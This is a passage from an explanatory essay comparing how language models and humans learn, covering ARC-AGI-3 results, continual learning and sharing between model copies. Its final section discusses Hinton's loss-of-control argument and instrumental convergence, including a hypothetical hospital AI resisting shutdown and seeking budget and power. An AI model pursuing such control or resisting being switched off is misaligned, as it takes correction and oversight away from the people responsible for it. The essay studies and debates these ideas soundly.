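To make the rule last without notes, the developer has to change the model's parameters, and stating the rule once is a poor way to do this. Training on the sentence "adjectives come after nouns" mainly makes the model more likely to produce that sentence. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. When later prompted to play Pangolin, the models could answer in German only if the training had included many paraphrases of each description, whereas a person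 would need to hear the description only once.

Some tasks are hard to explain in words to anybody. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that if a prompt carries too little information to tell two tasks apart, more training can't remove the resulting error. In one example, a patient's pain can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Patients at 0.61 and 0.69 both report a 7. The best guess for either is 0.65, and a typical error of about 0.03 remains however good the model is.

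The proof doesn't show that models learn more slowly than people, because a doctor who heard only the number would make the same error. It does help explain why a new employee learns more from a week beside a colleague than from a page of instructions, which is often all a model gets.

### A guess from one number

People often have to work out a rule from examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared how people and models do this in the number game. The player sees up to four numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges whether other numbers from 1 to 100 also belong. After seeing 2, 4 and 6, for instance, most people would probably accept 80 and reject 81.

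The human answers came from an existing dataset with 255 sets of examples, in which at least nine people had judged each number. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same sets to OpenAI's o1-mini, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and repeated this ten times. After a single example, such as 10, people thought nearby numbers and other multiples of 5 might belong. The model mostly accepted only the example. It began to find rules with two or three examples.

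To work out why, the researchers compared both with a Bayesian model, a formula for how an ideal guesser would weigh the possibilities. The model starts with a list of concepts and a prior probability for each, then gives more weight to concepts that make the examples more likely. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. Fifty numbers up to 100 are even, so the chance of drawing 2 and then 8 from them is 1 in 2,500. Only six numbers from 2 to 64 are powers of 2, so the chance of drawing the same examples from them is 1 in 36. The examples therefore make "powers of 2" much more probable relative to "even numbers". The model then averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is.

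One concept on the list contains only the number 10, so if it is the right concept, the example has to be 10. A guesser that ignores the priors and picks the concept that best fits the example will choose this one and never generalize to other numbers. Of all the versions of the formula, the one that worked this way matched o1-mini best and people worst. With four examples, the full formula described o1-mini about as well as it described people.

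The game has no correct answer after one number, so accepting only 10 could be a cautious reading of the question rather than an inability to generalise. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024, and the other models in the study (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B), which generalised even less, are about as old. Bazigaran and Sohn recommend repeating the test on newer models.

### Games without instructions

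Newer models have taken a much harder test. In March 2026 a foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the rules. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, and learns how they behave by running into them. The games need only basic ideas such as objects and movement, so specialist knowledge doesn't help.

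ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which people solved every game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes.

The score measures how much experience a model needs compared with a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

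score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A model that needs fewer actions than the person scores 100 per cent, the maximum. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. The foundation at first based "human actions" on the second-best of ten people who were new to the game, which is a fairly demanding standard. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking does not lower a model's score.

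The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. In April the foundation revised its results and put Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent. The games' format didn't seem to be the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one known game when researchers gave it a strategy program written by hand for that game. It then scored 0 on an unfamiliar game.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on the foundation's own test software. The figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

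| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March release, revised figure) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and it probably lost most of the other 37 points on levels where it never worked out the rules. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to work out a game and then play it about as efficiently as a person, or not to work it out at all. If Astra had instead finished every level at the same pace, its score would mean that it used about 26 per cent more actions than people.

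### What the model remembers between moves

Astra's other score, 99.9 per cent, came from a different harness, the program that shows the model each screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model writes notes and decides which to carry forward. Astra's notes were unusually compact, using a private shorthand to record where the objects were and which changes to make in which order. In the second harness, called Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software compresses the history when it gets too long.

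The dispute over which harness is fair began with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI writes that it was puzzled that a model which had solved an open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With the reasoning kept and the history compressed, Sol scored 38.3 per cent, up from 7.8. Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are available to every customer and were not designed for the benchmark. The foundation now reports both kinds of score.

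People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second harness seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the results came from different harnesses. The closest comparison for Astra's score is the 38.3 per cent that OpenAI got for Sol with similar settings.

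With its reasoning preserved, Astra finished 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and on average it used about half as many. The median player is easier to beat than the second-best of ten, but ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It now accepts that Astra has passed people on this measure.

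The result is measured in actions, and a model can think for a long time between them. Byrnes's objection to imagined practice applies here too, since Astra could be working through far more possibilities than a person does in ten minutes. Cost is a rough guide to how much computation it used. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. Even if that covered all 110 games outside the public demonstration set, it comes to about $170 per game, while the human players were paid about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in this harness, but that run cost more than the one at maximum reasoning, so that score also took a lot of computation.

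Astra did all this learning in context. Its parameters did not change from the first level to the last, and the rules it discovered were recorded only in its notes and stored reasoning.

### Did practice on similar games produce the rise?

The foundation doesn't publish the games behind its official scores, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. A developer could still invent thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. Sutskever told Patel that something like this probably happens even when nobody intends to cheat, because companies want good test scores on release day and their teams borrow ideas from the tests when they build practice problems for reinforcement learning.

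Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect training on similar games. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format was public, and it scored twenty times as high as Opus 4.8. The Decoder compared this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about level with two other leading models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it described the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised them rather than worked them out by playing. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined the rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The ARC Prize Foundation credits the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

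Practice probably explains a good part of Opus 5's gain. The Witness results don't show how much of Astra's much larger gain it explains.

Skill gained through practice is still real learning. Many of the human players had presumably spent years on video games, and familiar clues helped people a lot in Dubey and colleagues' game. If Astra practised on many invented games and can now work out a new one in half the moves a person needs, it has learned something general about games. It may not have learned anything about how to start an unfamiliar office job. Unlike most jobs, the ARC-AGI-3 games always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a definite end. ARC Prize cites these limits as a reason not to call Astra a general intelligence, even though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated.

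Since September, anyone arguing that language models can't learn tasks absent from their training has had to limit the claim to tasks that are longer, messier or further from what developers can train models on. The broader claim was still reasonable in March.

### Sutskever's claim about generalisation

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His main example was a programming session in which the user points out a bug, and the model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever found it hard to understand how a system could do this and also score so well on difficult programming tests. He said a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make such mistakes.

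Sutskever thinks people may have a better way of judging their own progress. A learner driver can feel immediately that a turn went badly, without an examiner in the car. Engineers call this kind of internal estimate a value function. Sutskever suggested that emotions play this role in people, based on a single case he recalled reading about. A man who lost his emotions through brain damage could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever also said that a model without a value function can achieve anything that it could with one, only more slowly, so value functions can't be his whole explanation.

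Astra's results are good evidence against a broad version of Sutskever's claim. The games gave it little feedback, and it had to guess the goal, notice when its guesses were wrong and correct them, which is roughly what he admired in the learner driver. Progress in mathematics is further evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in the theory of networks that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the model had no existing proof to copy.

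But Sutskever's claim was about how much training it takes to become good at something, and the new results mostly don't measure that. The student in his example who practised for 10,000 hours would also solve a new competition problem quickly, so quick solutions don't distinguish him from the student who practised for 100. To know which student Astra resembles, we would need to know how many practice games it had played before it played the foundation's, and OpenAI hasn't said.

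A useful experiment would be to invent an unfamiliar type of task, keep it secret, and measure how much a finished model and a group of adults improve over the first hour and over the first month. The model could easily improve more in the first hour. It would be much less likely to do so over the month, because it would have to retain what it learned.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

Sutskever doesn't regard people as general intelligences in the usual sense, because everyone lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning on the job instead. Learning new things without losing earlier skills is called continual learning, and it is hard for neural networks because many skills share the same parameters.

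In the bakery network, for example, correcting the bell prediction also damaged the bread prediction. Later visits repaired the damage because the smell of bread was still there every morning. If the network had trained only on bells for a month, the damage would have remained.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to a number and then trained it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first. Schoolchildren sometimes mix up their sums, but learning to add two doesn't make them forget how to add one.

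Developers can prevent most of this by mixing old material into the new training. That works for a company that retrains its model every few months, but it is too slow and expensive for teaching a model what a customer explained in one conversation.

One alternative is to change only a few parameters. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which any piece of text activates only a small number. When new facts arrived, they trained just those slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. They then measured how far the model's score fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

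| Training method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 89% |
| A small set of added parameters (LoRA, a common cheap method) | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned the new facts equally well each time. This is a large improvement, but the facts were simple, and a skill such as negotiating may not fit into a few slots.

How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes a model to forget less than training it to copy examples does, even when it becomes equally good at the new task. They think this is because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model could already give, and so changes its behaviour less.

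A model may also learn more from a text by rewriting it first, much as a student takes notes in her own words. Adam Zweiger and colleagues tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Before training on a set of passages, their model correctly answered 32.7 per cent of questions about them without seeing the text. Training on the passages themselves raised this to only 33.5 per cent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out a passage's implications, and training on these notes raised the score to 47.0 per cent. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually lost what it had learned from the earlier ones.

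Some systems change their parameters to solve a single puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with 7 million parameters and no pretraining had become competitive on the foundation's older benchmarks by repeatedly improving their answer to each task. This shows that a small network can learn useful things from very little data, but a network trained separately for each puzzle doesn't accumulate experience as a person does over a career.

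### Learning from videos by keeping notes

The other approach is to leave the parameters alone and give the model a better notebook. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, tested this on chess. They collected 72 YouTube videos on 12 openings, used 48 for learning and wrote 110 multiple-choice questions from the other 24. Their system builds its notebook in four steps:

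- It picks moments from a video and writes a question about what the teacher explains at each one.
- It keeps only the questions that the model gets wrong without help.
- It writes the lessons up as chapters of a textbook, rewrites the chapters behind any wrong answers, and keeps a new version only if the score improves.
- When a new question arrives, the model reads the table of contents, chooses three chapters and answers with those in front of it.

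GPT-5.2 wrote the textbook, and four models used it.

| Model | No textbook | After 12 videos | After 48 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 48% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 39% | 55% |

The textbook also helped in actual games. When GPT-5.2 with the textbook played GPT-5.2 without it, the copy with the textbook had the better position in 69 per cent of games after three moves and in 62.5 per cent after five.

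To compare the models with people, Zhao and colleagues watched the videos and answered the questions themselves. They scored higher than the models and often needed only one good video to understand an opening. This is very weak evidence, as they acknowledge. They had designed the test, they answered the questions again after each batch of videos, and they may have already known some chess. The result is still what most people would expect, because three teachers explaining the same opening mostly repeat each other, and a person would notice the repetition.

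A second experiment, with videos about Photoshop, better shows how far the model's learning carries over to new material. After 16 videos, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 98.7 per cent of the questions that the system had used to improve its notes, but only 49.7 per cent of questions from new videos. Without notes, it had scored 38.4 per cent on the first set and 21.2 per cent on the second. The notes more than doubled the score on new questions, but the 49-point gap seems to fit Sutskever's complaint that models do well mainly on what they have practised.

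A notebook also gets harder to use as it grows. In the chess experiment, the three chapters that the model chose included the right opening only half the time. Each video adds about 240 tokens to the table of contents, so after about 4,000 videos the table alone would fill a model's working space of a million tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting it into levels. It is less clear what to do about skills that are hard to write down, such as driving. Few people could write a good enough driving manual, and drivers don't consult one at each junction.

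One advantage of written notes over human memory is that they are easier to share. The other three models used GPT-5.2's textbook without any changes, while a chess player who has watched all 48 videos can't pass on what she learned nearly as easily. Building the textbook with a cheap model costs about 38 cents per video.

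## Can many copies learning together make up for slow learning by each?

GPT-5.2 passed lessons to other models in words through its chess textbook, much as people teach each other. Identical copies of one model can share what they learn more directly, by combining the changes to their parameters. Hinton's second argument is that this makes groups of digital networks better learners than groups of people. If he is right, the group could learn fast even if each copy learned slowly.

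### Why nobody can copy a brain

Digital hardware uses a lot of energy to be exact, but that exactness lets a model's parameters give practically the same results on any suitable machine. Engineers could destroy every chip that runs a model, then load the saved parameters onto new chips and run it again. Stellar Moments' *Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a summary of a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, reports that Hinton jokingly compared this to resurrection.

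An analog computer saves energy by using a physical process to do arithmetic. A voltage represents the signal, and a component's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents the strength of the connection. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the two by carrying current, whereas a digital chip needs about 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers. But no two analog components are exactly alike. If one passes slightly too much current, training compensates by adjusting others, so the learned strengths suit only that piece of hardware.

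Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which builds on his forward-forward algorithm, adds that hardware and software are no longer clearly separate in such a system. A brain's synapse strengths, for example, fit its own neurons and wiring, so they would be useless in another person's brain.

A mortal computer can still teach a younger one by having the younger one imitate its outputs, roughly as a teacher does with a class. Hinton asked his audience at Queen's to imagine a thousand students who each take one of the university's thousand courses and keep averaging their connection strengths. After a few years, every student would know all thousand courses. TeamDay's *How LLMs Actually Understand Language* quotes his conclusion that digital computation is "just better" if energy is cheap.

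### A sentence against a trillion parameters

Hinton supports this argument by comparing how much information each method can carry. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can send 16 trillion bits to another copy, as much as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds without a break would need about 25,000 years to say that much. A network link that carries 400 billion bits per second, an ordinary speed in an AI data centre, can transfer it in 40 seconds.

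Hinton's own figures vary. He said on the Big Technology Podcast that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per connection, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information according to the abstract of his 2025 lecture at the University of Bristol, and billions of times according to the Queen's lecture. All these figures describe how much information is sent, which can be very different from how much the receiver learns.

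*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. At full scale, Meta ran 128 copies, each spread over 128 chips. Together the copies read about 16 million tokens between corrections, or about 125,000 each. At Shannon's rate of roughly 4 bits per token, 125,000 tokens hold about 500,000 bits. To share what it learned at 16 bits per parameter, each copy would have to send 6.5 trillion bits, or 13 million for every bit it had read. It can't have learned more from the text than the text contained, so nearly all of the message is redundant.

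The mismatch can be even larger in reinforcement learning. A copy may work on a programming problem for an hour and receive only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of feedback, but its proposed changes still take up the same 6.5 trillion bits.

Engineers have also found the redundancy by experiment. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Yujun Lin and colleagues had each copy send only its largest changes and save the small ones until they added up to something large enough to send. They found that 99.9 per cent of the usual exchange was unnecessary, and their networks reached the same accuracy with messages 270 to 600 times smaller.

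Counting bits also undervalues language, because a sentence can make use of what the listener already knows. A lorry driver who hears the short message "The bridge is closed" can replan a whole day's deliveries using what she knows about the roads, her customers and her lorry.

Models can teach by imitation too, and they convey more information this way than a teacher does in a class. A person who says a word reveals only that word, whereas a model can pass on the probability it gave to each of about 32,000 possible tokens. Even the tiny probabilities are informative. A network shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one, and a network trained to imitate it can learn from the difference.

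Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small network to imitate a larger one on handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the small network's examples. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of 3s once the researchers had adjusted it to give that answer more often. It had learned what a 3 looks like from certain 2s and 8s to which the larger network gave a small probability of being a 3. This method, called distillation, works even between networks with different designs, so it doesn't depend on exact copying.

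### How copies combine what they learn

In ordinary training, the copies average their proposed changes before every correction. Suppose three copies read a contract, a recipe and a chess commentary, and backpropagation gives changes to one parameter of +0.3 for the first copy, −0.1 for the second and +0.1 for the third. The average is +0.1, and all three copies make that change, so they are still identical when they start the next batch of text.

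For *n* copies, the rule is

change = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where each *g* is one copy's proposed change. A single machine would get exactly the same answer if it read all the texts itself before correcting the parameter. So the copies don't add a new kind of learning to backpropagation. They let a developer do in months what would take one copy decades.

Copies can also go much longer without communicating. In *DiLoCo*, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had eight copies each make 500 corrections before combining their total changes. This took 500 times less communication than combining changes after every correction, and the resulting model was just as good. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million parameters, but the result suggests that copies in distant data centres could learn together over fairly ordinary connections.

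Averaging the copies works only if they start from the same parameters. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks on different handwritten digits. The average of the two networks was better than either one when both had started with the same random parameters, but worse than either when they had started with different ones.

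The bakery network suggests why. One network might use its first middle unit for bells and its second for bread, while another does the reverse. Both predict well, but if you average their weights, each unit responds half to bells and half to bread. Two brains differ far more than these two networks do, so people couldn't average their synapses even if they had the equipment.

### Why adding copies brings less and less

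Each copy's proposed change is partly a lesson that applies generally and partly an accident of the text it read. Averaging the changes from 100 copies shrinks the accidental part to about a tenth. After that, adding copies mostly confirms a direction that is already clear. The network still needs many corrections, one after another, because each can only be small and the best direction changes along the way.

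Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) measured this effect in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If each copy reads a fixed amount per correction, their formula becomes

corrections needed = *S* × (1 + *c*/*n*)

*S* is the number of corrections training would need even with unlimited copies, *n* is the number of copies, and *c* is the number of copies at which training takes 2*S* corrections. The total experience is proportional to 1 + *n*/*c*. The table uses an invented task for which *c* is 1,000.

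| Copies | Speed compared with one copy | Total experience compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 times | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 91 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 500 times | 2 times |
| 10,000 | 910 times | 11 times |
| 100,000 | 991 times | 101 times |

The first hundred copies speed up training almost in proportion to their number. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 makes training 9 per cent faster but uses nine times as much experience.

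This limit varies greatly between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that training could make good use of tens of thousands of pictures per correction in image recognition, and of millions of observations in the video game Dota 2. Kaplan and colleagues put the figure for their largest language models at 1 to 2 million tokens. The limit rises as a model improves, because the easy lessons are obvious in any text and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart from chance patterns. This favours Hinton, since the hardest skills can use the most copies.

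### Ten thousand copies against one person

Suppose a person can learn to run a warehouse in a year, and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. One copy would take 1,000 years. But if 10,000 copies each run a different warehouse and share what they learn perfectly, they gather 1,000 years of experience in about five weeks, so the group learns ten times faster than the person.

The calculation is

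group's speed ÷ person's speed = (copies × sharing efficiency × pace) ÷ experience needed

Sharing efficiency is 1 if nothing is lost in sharing. Pace is how fast each copy goes through experience, and both pace and the experience needed are relative to a person's. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Group compared with one person |
|---|---|
| 10,000 copies, perfect sharing, 1,000 times the experience | 10 times faster |
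| Each model needs a million times the experience | 100 times slower |
| Returns diminish as in the table above | 9 per cent slower |
| Only 200 warehouses will take a copy | 5 times slower |
| Copies practise in an accurate simulation at 100 times normal speed | 1,000 times faster |

Diminishing returns alone are enough to remove the tenfold advantage. Of the changes in the table, only simulation makes the group faster, which helps explain why models have improved so much at games, mathematics and programming. A computer can check proofs or run code millions of times a day, but nobody has a simulator that shows how a warehouse's staff will react to a new shift system.

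When the relevant experience is rare, it limits how fast the group can learn, however many copies there are. If a doctor learns to recognise a rare disease from 20 patients, the copies would need 20,000 at the same ratio of 1,000 to one. If there were 500 new cases a year worldwide, that would take 40 years, unless the copies could learn from old records instead. A doctor who sees ten cases a year at a specialist clinic would need two years.

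Experience that comes slowly has a similar effect when each step depends on the one before. If a treatment takes five years to show results and researchers need three rounds of trials, each designed from the results of the last, the work takes fifteen years. Ten thousand copies can run more trials in each round, but they can't start the second round before the first has finished.

Huszár objected to Hinton in 2023 that ten thousand teachers are little help if each lesson teaches very little. For example, if one copy trains on a statement of his word-order rule, "adjectives come after nouns", its parameters change slightly and it barely learns the rule. If 10,000 copies train on the same sentence, each produces the same slight change, so averaging them gives no more than one copy's change. The extra copies help only if they train on different material, such as 10,000 sentences that each use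 the rule. Somebody has to find or write those sentences, while a person needs to hear the rule only once.

Huszár's objection shows that copies sharing what they learn can't make up for poor sample efficiency when a lesson exists in only one place. The objection is much weaker for skills like driving or programming, where different copies can easily get different experience.

### Do copies learn while people use them?

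Hinton often describes sharing as if it happened all the time. In 2023 he said, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A columnist on the South Korean news site OhmyNews argues that this gives the public a false picture, because chatbots do nearly all their learning while a company prepares a new version, not in real time.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a similar complaint. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that most machine learning transfers people's existing knowledge to "static, non-learning AI", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). He expects systems that learn from their own experience to come next. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's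 *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he considers it just learning.

The OhmyNews columnist is right about the usual practice, but some of the column's other objections are weaker. One is that one server's data may push a parameter down while another's pushes it up. This happens at almost every correction in ordinary training, and averaging handles it well enough. It becomes a problem when each server's data is correct for its own users. If a Norwegian office and a Brazilian office each teach their copy of a model the local tax deadline, the combined model will give wrong answers in both countries unless it learns to connect each date with its country.

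Two machines also rarely produce exactly the same numbers because of small rounding differences, but these differences are much smaller than the random variation that training already tolerates.

Google has shown that copies of a model can learn from people's use of them. Andrew Hard and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, trained the model that suggests the next word on a phone's keyboard. Each phone calculated changes to the model from its owner's typing and sent Google those changes but not the text. Google averaged the changes and sent out the improved model. About 1.5 million phones took part over four or five days. The model had only 1.4 million parameters, and a phone couldn't train a modern chatbot this way, but the method is roughly the one Hinton describes.

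Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has applied the idea to larger models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a model that suggests programmers' next edits more than 400 million times a day. Cursor counts accepted suggestions as successes and rejected ones as mistakes, trains the model centrally on these results, and gives everyone the new version. Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next update takes one and a half to two hours. The improved model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) extends the method to Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours.

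A few hours isn't "instantly", but no profession has ever spread a lesson to all its members that quickly. The lesson from any one programmer is tiny, so the method relies on hundreds of millions of suggestions a day, and on knowing clearly and immediately whether they succeeded. A lawyer may not find out for years whether a clause in a contract was a mistake, and her firm may not let an AI company train on its clients' secrets. Learning from use should therefore spread much faster through programming than through most other office work.

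### Paying for slow learning once

Even if a group of copies takes longer to learn than a person, a company can make any number of further copies once training is over. In the warehouse example, the copies need 1,000 years of experience in total, the same as 1,000 people who each train for a year. If more than 1,000 warehouses need a manager, the model uses less experience per manager than people would, even though it learns only a thousandth as much from each year.

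Patel makes the same argument in terms of money. He imagines somebody with a learning disability who has to read every public program on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would finish it near retirement and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can read the same code quickly on a huge number of chips and then work for millions of customers at once. If training costs $1 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each session.

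This argument depends on how many people need the same skill. Suppose a small firm has its own method of filing invoices, and teaching it to a model costs $1 million in examples and computation. If the firm uses the skill 1,000 times before replacing the model, the training costs $1,000 per use. A new employee could learn the method from a coworker in an afternoon.

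## If models learn better than brains, is losing control of them more likely?

Even if a model learns slowly, a company can pay to train it once and end up with a very capable system. Hinton fears that people could lose control of such models, meaning that nobody could correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that were acting against people's interests. His argument starts with how well machines learn, but some of its steps need a different kind of evidence.

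### Hinton's argument step by step

Hinton gave most of the argument at EmTech Digital in 2023, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. It has four steps:

1. Digital networks learn better than brains, because they hold more knowledge in fewer connections and share it between copies.
2. They will therefore become more capable than people.
3. A system that pursues goals and can choose its own subgoals will find that more control helps it reach them.
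4. People will be less capable than the system, so they won't be able to stop it.

The comparison between machines and brains mainly supports step 2. It is also relevant to step 4, because a fast learner is harder to oversee. It provides almost no evidence for step 3, because we can't infer what a system will try to do from how well it learns.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on the other steps. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that machines overtake people within twenty years, a 50 per cent chance that such machines then seek control at people's expense, and a 50 per cent chance that people fail to stop them. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If research on learning made it certain that machines would overtake people, the risk would rise only to 25 per cent. If a new training method instead cut the chance that the machines seek control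 to 5 per cent, the risk would fall to 2 per cent.

### From better learning to greater capability

Sharing between copies is probably the advantage in step 1 that most supports step 2, because it lets a model train on far more than any person could read. Knowledge per connection matters less, since a developer who needs more connections can buy more chips.

In an interview with Jon Stewart, which Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* reproduces, Hinton said that a friend who knows a subject well is probably a bit better than a language model. But on the American programme *Firing Line* in November 2026, he said AI could become more intelligent than people within three to ten years, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). One of his reasons was that AI systems will soon write their own code and use it to make themselves smarter.

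He expects the difference to become very large. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he compared people facing a far superior AI to rats, which will never understand prime numbers. According to El Cronista, he added that if such an AI told you something was true, you had better believe it.

Step 2 could be true even if step 1 were false. AlphaZero became far better than any person at chess and Go, even though it learned far less from each game than people do. So evidence that people learn more from each example doesn't refute step 2, but it does suggest that machines will overtake people later in fields where practice is scarce.

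### Why control helps with almost any goal

Suppose a hospital gives an AI system the goal of never running out of any medicine. The system would be more likely to succeed with a larger budget, access to other hospitals' supplies and a guarantee that nobody could switch it off, even though nobody told it to seek power. Hinton made the same point in 2023 when he called getting more control "a very good subgoal". Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means.

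Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case, a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. If we pick the system's goal at random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. With *n* outcomes that require staying on, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

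This result applies to a perfect planner with a random goal, but developers don't choose goals at random, and a trained network isn't a perfect planner. Turner himself has since argued against using the theorem to predict what trained models will do. The theorem is good evidence that control is often useful, but much weaker evidence that a particular model will seek control.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has long rejected step 3. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution. High rank helped our ancestors survive and have children, but machines have no such history, so they could be very intelligent without wanting to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation.

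They are probably right that intelligence doesn't produce an urge to dominate, but even without that urge, the hospital system would resist being switched off because it can't order medicine while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a 2019 online debate, using the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. It is reasonable to hope that engineers will add safeguards, but they also have to know which ones work. And if intelligence and goals are separate, as Pinker argues, then making a system more intelligent won't give it good goals either.

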